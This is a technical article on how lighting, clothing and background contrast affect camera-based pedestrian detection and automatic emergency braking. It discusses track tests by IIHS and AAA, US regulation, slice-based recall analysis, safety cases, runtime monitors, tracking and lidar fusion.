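Kidd and Spivey measured the light arriving at the crosswalk but not the luminance of the dummy or the scene behind it, so their experiment can't show how braking depends on the contrast at the dummy's outline. The highway administration also recommends placing lamps at least 3 metres before the crosswalk, so that pedestrians look brighter than their background. A lamp behind the crosswalk could produce the same 20 lux on the road but leave the person as a dark silhouette. Photographing the dummy with a calibrated luminance camera in every condition would let researchers relate the measured contrast to the distance at which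 the car first responds.

### Why bright strips differ from a bright person

A few bright strips on a black outfit change the image differently from white clothing. The table illustrates this with invented grey values: 15 for a dark road behind the person, 20 for black cloth, 200 for white cloth, and 255, the maximum, for reflective material. The strips cover a tenth of the body and the jacket covers half.

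| Outfit | Foreground brightness, body only | Difference in grey value at the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.08 | 5 |
| Black with strips | 0.17 | 5 along the cloth, 240 at the strips |
| Reflective jacket, black trousers | 0.54 | 240 along the jacket, 5 along the trousers |
| White | 0.78 | 185 throughout |

A plot of recall against foreground brightness would place the person wearing reflective strips among the dark pedestrians, even though some of that person's pixels have the highest possible value. White clothing gives a complete outline. The strips leave most of the outline as faint as before and add short, very strong edges that don't follow it. The jacket outlines the upper body but leaves the legs dark.

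Kidd and Spivey call the cause unclear but suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as a segmented form instead of a whole person. Another possible explanation is that people in black with bright bands on their joints are probably rare in training data. Light from the strips could also scatter in the lens enough to hide the cloth around them.

A change in exposure is less likely, because the strips cover too little of the image to shift its average brightness much until the car is very close.

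The black cloth alone can't explain the missing response, because the CX-5 slowed for the same cloth without strips. Replacing the reflective strips with matt white ones of the same shape could narrow down the cause. The likely problem would be the pattern if the cars still didn't brake, or the strips' extreme brightness if they did.

Strong point-like lights can also affect the detection of other objects. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Fujitsu reported in 2025 that flashing emergency lights disrupt camera-based detection of cars in the dark. They did not study pedestrian detection.

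### High-visibility clothing by day and at night

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on fluorescent fabric rather than black. Kidd and Spivey thought such fabric might keep the human form recognisable but left the question to future research. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested similar clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). Its dummy wore either standard, non-reflective clothing or a shirt and trousers that meet ANSI Class 3, an American standard for high-visibility clothing.

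The cars were a 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each approached at 40 km/h while the dummy crossed at 5 km/h. The drivers released the accelerator within half a second of a warning but never touched the brake. At night, the cars used low beams on a track without street lighting. There were five runs in each condition. Each cell gives the number of runs with a warning, then the number in which the car avoided the dummy.

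| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Camry | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Malibu | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Model 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 4 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |
| All (of 20) | 20, 18 | 20, 19 | 17, 12 | 15, 13 |

At night, the cars avoided 12 collisions when the dummy wore standard clothing and 13 when it wore high-visibility clothing. The totals were similar because the Malibu and the Model 3 avoided the dummy more often when it wore high-visibility clothing, while the Accord stopped responding to it.

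The Accord's change could still be due to chance. The car responded in three of its ten night runs, all with standard clothing. If clothing made no difference, there would be a one in twelve chance of all three responses falling among the five runs with standard clothing. An effect of clothing is more credible given the earlier result for the CR-V, another Honda, which never braked for the reflective jacket or the strips. The two cars may share software or sensors, though neither test establishes that.

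The three other cars warned of the dummy in every night run with high-visibility clothing, so reflective strips on bright fabric are not a problem for every system. AAA used different cars and a different arrangement of reflective material from Kidd and Spivey, so comparing the two studies isn't a clean test of the explanation that black cloth breaks up the human form.

The daytime runs are a more direct test of bright pedestrians, because a fluorescent outfit makes the whole body bright in full daylight. All four cars warned the driver in every run. This is evidence against a severe loss of detection for brightly dressed people, but recall could still be lower in single images. A car travelling at 40 km/h takes 1.8 seconds to cover 20 metres. If its camera takes 30 images a second, it captures about 54 images in that time. The network could miss the dummy in a third of them, and the car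 could still warn the driver in time.

AAA had tested earlier versions of the same four models in 2019, and none of them warned or braked in any of 16 night runs. The newer versions avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, which is a large improvement. The comparison doesn't show whether better cameras, networks or braking software produced it.

### Failure to brake and failure to detect

The Tesla's daytime runs show that automatic braking is a poor measure of recall. When the dummy wore standard clothing, the car warned the driver 24 to 27 metres before the dummy in all five runs but never braked automatically. It hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h. A test that recorded only automatic braking would count five missed detections, although the warnings show that the car detected something in its path each time.

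The other three runs count as avoided collisions. AAA attributes them to regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver releases the accelerator. But that braking reached only 0.2 g, a fifth of gravitational acceleration. Stopping from 40 km/h at this rate takes about 31 metres, more than the car had. The car had probably slowed just enough for the dummy to move out of its path.

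In two of its night runs, the Malibu began to brake just under 9 metres from the dummy. It avoided the dummy by 1.2 metres in one run, but braked less hard in the other and hit it at 35 km/h. In the run that ended in a collision, the network may have stopped detecting the dummy after braking began, or the software may have cancelled the braking for another reason. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because carmakers don't publish the networks or their confidence scores.

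The distance of the first warning is a better guide to detection than the final outcome. By day, the Accord warned 17 to 18 metres from the dummy in standard clothing. At night it warned later, at 7 to 11 metres, or not at all. The Camry's warning distances were about the same by day and at night. Warning distance is still an imperfect measure of detection, because software can wait for several detections, or for a higher collision risk, before it warns the driver.

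Radar further complicates the comparison with camera-based detectors. Two of the three cars that Kidd and Spivey tested had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the Honda and the Mazda had it. That car still didn't brake in any run with the reflective strips. Clothing should have little effect on radar, so the software probably required the camera to confirm that the object was a person. For the cars that responded well, the tests can't show how much the camera contributed.

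All these tests put a dummy in the car's path, so they don't measure false alarms, and neither does recall. Light can also cause false alarms. Truck drivers have reported braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. In 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road.

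### Night-time requirements and investigations

In March 2022, IIHS and a sister organisation petitioned NHTSA to require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark. More than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

The agency issued such a rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. It covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. These vehicles must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The IIHS and AAA clothing tests used 25 mph. At a steady deceleration of 1 g, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 25 mph and 21 metres from 45 mph. A warning at 7 to 11 metres, like the Accord's at night, would be far too late to avoid a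 collision at 45 mph.

The current automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers is 1 September 2029. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, citing preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speed and in low light. The 2029 date stands unless the agency adopts the change, although some coverage, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, presents the delay as settled.

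Carmakers and safety groups disagree about what the test results justify. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large manufacturers, sued in January 2025 to overturn the rule. It argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology and would make cars brake erratically, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Its best-known objection is about stopping for other vehicles at up to 62 mph rather than about detecting pedestrians at night. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users in a statement quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026).

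AAA's track results partly support both sides. The Camry avoided the dummy in all ten night runs, so a car already on sale could handle that scenario at 25 mph. The Accord and the Malibu did not avoid it reliably.

Consumer ratings put pressure on manufacturers, but a car with a poor rating can still be sold. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, has included night-time pedestrian tests since 2018. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian AEB to its ratings from model year 2026 but postponed this by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

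Ratings depend on what the dummy wears. In the standard IIHS test, it wears a black shirt and blue trousers. The CR-V earned the second-highest grade, "advanced", in the IIHS night test with the dummy in those clothes, yet it didn't brake at all for the dummy in the reflective jacket. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly, and they recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing.

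None of these track tests reproduces a low sun shining into the camera. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Such crashes can reveal hazards that track tests leave out, but without the recorded images and detections, investigators can't tell whether the network missed the person or the software responded too late.

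## What the findings mean for claims of reliability

Before a carmaker puts an automated vehicle on the road, it has to show that the vehicle will detect pedestrians reliably. A single recall figure is poor evidence of reliability, because average recall can be high even if the detector misses most people in one slice (a subset of test cases that share a property, such as a weak outline).

### How an average hides a weak slice

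Overall recall depends on how common each slice is:

Overall recall = Σ (share of pedestrians in the slice × recall in the slice)

Suppose a detector finds 40% of people with weak outlines and 92% of everyone else. If 5% of the people in the test set have weak outlines, overall recall is:

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.894

On a route where 30% of people have weak outlines, the same detector does much worse:

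0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.92 = 0.764

Anyone who claims 89% recall therefore has to state the mix of lighting and backgrounds the figure covers. An engineer who knows the recall under each condition can recalculate the average for another mix, but only if recall under each condition stays the same on the new roads. The comparisons between datasets give reason to doubt that it will.

Average recall can also rise while recall for people with weak outlines falls. If a software update raised recall for most people from 0.92 to 0.94 but halved it for people with weak outlines, overall recall on the first test set would rise from 0.894 to 0.903.

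### Operational design domains and triggering conditions

Developers usually present their evidence in a safety case, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes as documented evidence connected by a structured chain of arguments. Developers start with safety requirements for the whole vehicle and derive requirements for each component, such as the pedestrian detector. In his dissertation, Feifel (2025) developed a method for building such an argument for camera-based pedestrian detection.

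A safety case covers only the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to work. An ODD can exclude night or fog, but excluding pale walls would be impractical because the car would have to hand control back to the driver every time it passed one.

Weak outlines fit better under what ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions, which are circumstances that set off a hazard even though nothing in the vehicle is broken. *PCICF* (2025), a work on classifying pedestrian crossings, cites an example from the standard in which detection software may ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data. A pale coat in front of a pale wall could also be a triggering condition.

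The factors from the Volkswagen study can serve as a list of candidate slices to check for low recall. Low recall for pedestrians against smooth backgrounds is a hazard whether the background causes the misses or merely occurs alongside the cause. Engineers need to know which is true when they try to fix the problem.

ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document, covers AI in road vehicles. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from several sources, including the range of possible inputs and weaknesses that appear during operation. But *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 defines what developers must achieve without prescribing how to verify or quantify it.

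ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this hasn't happened for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can prompt a person to take over. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 therefore still has to decide which lighting slices to test and what recall each one needs.

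Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a template for connecting the two levels. In simplified form:

Crash rate = rate of dangerous situations × Σ (share of each condition × miss rate in that condition) × chance that a miss causes a crash

The sum is the slice average again, with miss rates instead of recall. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied the template to a car approaching a stopped vehicle. They assumed a speed of 40 km/h and a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, or 80 encounters an hour. With an average miss rate of 23% and the deliberately cautious assumption that every miss causes a crash, the result is about 18 crashes an hour. A realistic estimate would have to allow for the other frames in which the car could detect the vehicle.

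### A safety case for pedestrian crossings

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through part of a safety case for one situation, in which a self-driving car approaches a UK crossing by day, in varying weather, and must stop if someone is crossing. They used this situation to derive requirements for the detector and its data, and checked them against a network trained on JAAD, a public set of street videos from North America and Eastern Europe.

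| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify people on or near the crossing from 50 metres away | Most people in the images are much closer |
| Miss a person in no more than one of five frames | Not tested, for lack of suitable software |
| Include crossings of the types found in the UK | No British recordings |
| Include a sufficient range of environmental conditions | Some rain and snow, but no fog, sunset or varied sun positions |
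| Include the effects of camera faults, such as a scratched lens | No examples |

Limiting the ODD to daylight rules out night but not low sun, deep shade or pale walls. Writing down the requirements helped the check against JAAD expose some of these gaps before anyone relied on the detector.

The network's log-average miss rate was 29.0% for all people more than 50 pixels tall. Among fully visible people, the rate was 46.8% for those between 50 and 75 pixels tall and 7.5% for those between 200 and 400. People 50 metres away look small, so the overall figure probably understates the miss rate at the distance where the car has to decide whether to stop.

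Results for a subset of the data also need careful interpretation. In snowy scenes, the miss rate for the smallest fully visible people was only 39.3%. Snow may make dark clothes stand out, but the images came from just five locations, so the streets could explain the lower miss rate.

"Sufficient range" is too vague to test. For lighting, developers could divide boundary edge strength, foreground brightness and the height of the sun into intervals. They could then set a minimum number of people and a minimum recall for each interval and for the most dangerous combinations.

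The rule about five frames offers one way to choose that recall. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of meeting the rule would be:

P(at most one miss in five) = R⁵ + 5 × (1 − R) × R⁴

With a recall of 0.92, the detector would meet the rule in 95% of five-frame sequences, but with a recall of 0.40 it would do so in only 9%. The detector would need a recall of about 0.97 on a slice to meet the rule in 99% of sequences.

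Testing such a requirement takes many people. If the detector finds everyone in a slice, the number needed to show with 95% confidence that recall is at least R is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

To support a claim of 0.90 recall with 95% confidence, a test needs at least 29 people if the detector misses none of them, and more if it misses any. A claim of 0.99 needs at least 299. Smajić's CityPersons test images may contain only about 35 people who appear very bright, so even detecting all of them would barely support a claim of 0.90 for that group.

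### Evaluation by error category

Feifel and colleagues also argue against relying on an overall score. Their proposal appeared online in 2025 but carries a 2022 copyright notice, so it is older than it looks. They divide the people in the CityPersons validation images into five categories:

- clearly visible and close (348 people)
- clearly visible but farther away (1,269)
- hidden by objects (364)
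- hidden by other people (438)
- hidden by both (130)

Four types of network were each trained eleven times, and their ranking depended on the category of pedestrian. The type with the worst average miss rate on the usual "reasonable" subset, 11.6%, was second best for close, visible people, at 1.9%. The type that was second best on the reasonable subset, at 10.5%, was worst for close, visible people, at 2.8%. The figures for close people count only ghost detections, those unrelated to any real person, as false alarms. A carmaker that chose a network by the usual benchmark could therefore pick one that is worse at detecting the people a car is most likely to hit.

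Feifel and colleagues also looked for the highest confidence threshold that gave each network its lowest miss rate for close people. At these thresholds, 37 of the 44 networks detected all 348 of them, but even the network with the fewest ghost detections produced 0.48 per image.

None of the categories describes lighting. Splitting the close group further would quickly leave too few people in each subgroup to measure recall precisely. If 5% of the group had weak outlines, that would be 17 people, and detecting all of them would show only that recall for such people was at least 0.84.

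### Automated slice discovery

Testing by fixed categories, such as weather or light, can't reveal a weakness that nobody thought to look for. Slice discovery searches for groups of similar errors without needing labels for those categories. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to object detectors, whose errors depend on a small part of the image.

The software crops each detection or missed object, along with a region twice as large around it. An image encoder turns both crops into lists of numbers, and a clustering program groups the misses and false alarms that have similar lists. The software then adds similar correct detections to each group, calculates the group's recall and precision, and uses language models to suggest what the errors have in common.

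Grouping detections by their image crops partly solves a problem with the Volkswagen curves, where a false alarm can't be assigned to an interval of pedestrian brightness. A false alarm has an image crop like any other detection, so it can be assigned to a group.

The method treats isolated errors as noise, so errors under a rare combination of light and clothing may never form a group. The encoder may also miss a faint outline. The suggested explanation is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested experimentally, for example with edited images.

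Searching many groups also turns up bad results by chance. If a detector finds 90% of people under all conditions and a program examines 200 random groups of 50 people, the worst group will typically have 11 misses, a recall of 78%. Developers therefore need to measure a suspicious group again on new images before they treat its low recall as real.

### Monitors that warn during driving

Testing before launch can't cover every situation, so some researchers have built monitors that estimate whether the detector is working well while the car is driving. A car could then slow down in poor conditions even when its detector finds no pedestrians.

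The warning sign that Smajić suggests, low edge strength over the whole image, would probably catch few misses. If 5% of people appear in flagged images, and recall is 0.80 in those images and 0.89 elsewhere, the flagged images would contain only 9% of all missed people. The detector would still find four out of five people in the flagged images.

Kyutoku, Kawanishi and colleagues (2017), in *A Preliminary Study on Reliability Estimation of Pedestrian Detectors*, used seven brightness measures, including the mean, the variance and the share of saturated pixels. They altered the brightness and contrast of four daytime recordings and trained a model to predict the confidence threshold at which a detector would start to miss people. On a recording the model had not been trained on, its predictions were off by an average of 13.7 on a scale from 0 to 100.

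Kyutoku and colleagues did not consider this accurate enough. They suggest that brightness alone gives too little information about a detector that also uses other features. They don't report how accurate a constant guess would have been, so it is unclear how much the brightness measures contributed.

Salvi and colleagues combined brightness, contrast and blur with labels for weather, scene and time of day. Using BDD100k images, their software grouped similar conditions and identified which groups were associated with missed objects. Of the ten groups, two were associated with misses, one containing dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights and the other containing city streets on overcast days. The researchers excluded both from the operational design domain (ODD) and tested several monitors on the remaining 87% of the validation images.

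| Monitor | Missed object, flagged | Missed object, not flagged | No missed object, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

The percentages are shares of all images. The first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between rows mean little.

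Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety without interrupting the system too often. The table supports the claim about interruptions much better than the claim about safety. The monitor rarely gave a false warning, but it flagged only about 4% of the images with a missed object, while random warnings flagged about half. In a separate test, it caught none of the dangerous cases in which the detector missed a stopped car. Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to having already excluded the worst conditions, but the detector still missed objects in about 40% of the remaining images.

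A useful monitor would have to catch a large share of the dangerous misses on roads it hasn't seen before, early enough for the car to slow down. It would also have to do clearly better than warnings issued at random at the same rate.

False alarms make this difficult because dangerous misses are rare. Suppose 1% of frames contain one, and a monitor flags 80% of those frames and 5% of the others. Only 14% of its warnings would then be correct:

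(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.14

At ten frames a second, the detector would give a false warning about every two seconds. Requiring several warnings in a row would reduce the number of false alarms, but poor light can last for minutes, and a car that slowed down for every false alarm might be unusable.

A monitor based on the whole image can't recognise one faint person in an otherwise sharp scene. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) concludes that checking for missed objects requires a second source of sensor data.

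### Tracking over many frames

A common reply to concerns about recall is that a car doesn't depend on a single image. Tracking software connects detections over time and can keep estimating a person's position through a short gap in detections.

Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) partly support this. When a simulated car followed another vehicle, collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose, but only until it reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

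Long gaps in detection are rare if misses are independent. In Salvi and colleagues' example, the tracker loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The table applies this 14-frame limit to a pedestrian in the slice with a recall of 0.40.

| Assumption about misses | Chance of missing a given run of 14 frames |
|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 0.08% |
| Each miss has a 95% chance of continuing into the next frame | 31% |
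| The light decides the outcome for the whole approach | 60% |

Average recall is the same in all three rows, but the risk differs by a factor of more than 700. At ten frames a second, 14 frames last 1.4 seconds. A pale coat doesn't change in that time, and the wall behind it often doesn't either, so misses caused by weak outlines probably tend to persist. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so tracking should help more with misses caused by noise.

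Some lighting problems end as the car approaches, because the person grows larger in the image and may walk past a pale wall behind them. But in the IIHS clothing tests, the CR-V and CX-5 never braked for the dummy in reflective strips, so whatever went wrong lasted for the whole approach.

Tracking also needs a first detection. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) uses the movement of pixels between frames to check whether a person the detector has lost is still there. The method predicts the person's position from earlier detections, so it can't recover someone the detector has never found.

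Developers can test the reply by measuring the longest gap in detection for each person and comparing the results across slices. Salay and colleagues allow for this in their template, which developers can use to define a dangerous pattern, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames.

### Adding lidar

A second sensor could detect pedestrians the camera misses. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and clothing that matches the background in colour should affect it much less.

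Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera detector and one lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each object. For pedestrians, the results were:

| Found by | Share of pedestrians |
|---|---|
| Both | 28.4% |
| Camera only | 13.7% |
| Lidar only | 20.8% |
| Neither | 37.1% |

The camera and lidar each found people the other missed, but together they missed more than the 29% of pedestrians expected if their misses were independent. Lidar found 67% of the people the camera found and just 36% of those the camera missed. Distance probably explains much of this overlap, since faraway people cover few pixels and return few laser points. Across all object types, 5% of objects within 10 metres and 58% of those beyond 50 metres went undetected by both.

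Recall was also low because the scoring rule was strict. A detection had to overlap the object's true outline as seen from above, and a person's outline is so small that a modest position error counts as a miss. The shares are therefore a poor estimate of how many people a real car would fail to detect.

Cao and colleagues did not include lighting in their analysis. They point out that a label for a whole scene can't explain why the camera found one person and missed another, and that no dataset records exposure or reflectance for each object. Lidar may do better than 36% on people the camera misses because of a weak outline, but their results can't show this.

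In the slice where the camera's recall is 0.40, the two sensors together detect 88% of people if lidar detects 80% of those the camera misses, but only 62% if lidar detects 36% of them.

These figures assume that the car accepts detections from either sensor, which also means accepting false alarms from both. If the software requires both sensors to agree, adding lidar removes false alarms but can't recover anyone the camera missed. In the nuScenes test, accepting either sensor would find 63% of pedestrians, while requiring both would find 28%. A safety case that relies on a second sensor therefore has to include the combined system's recall and false alarms in each lighting condition.
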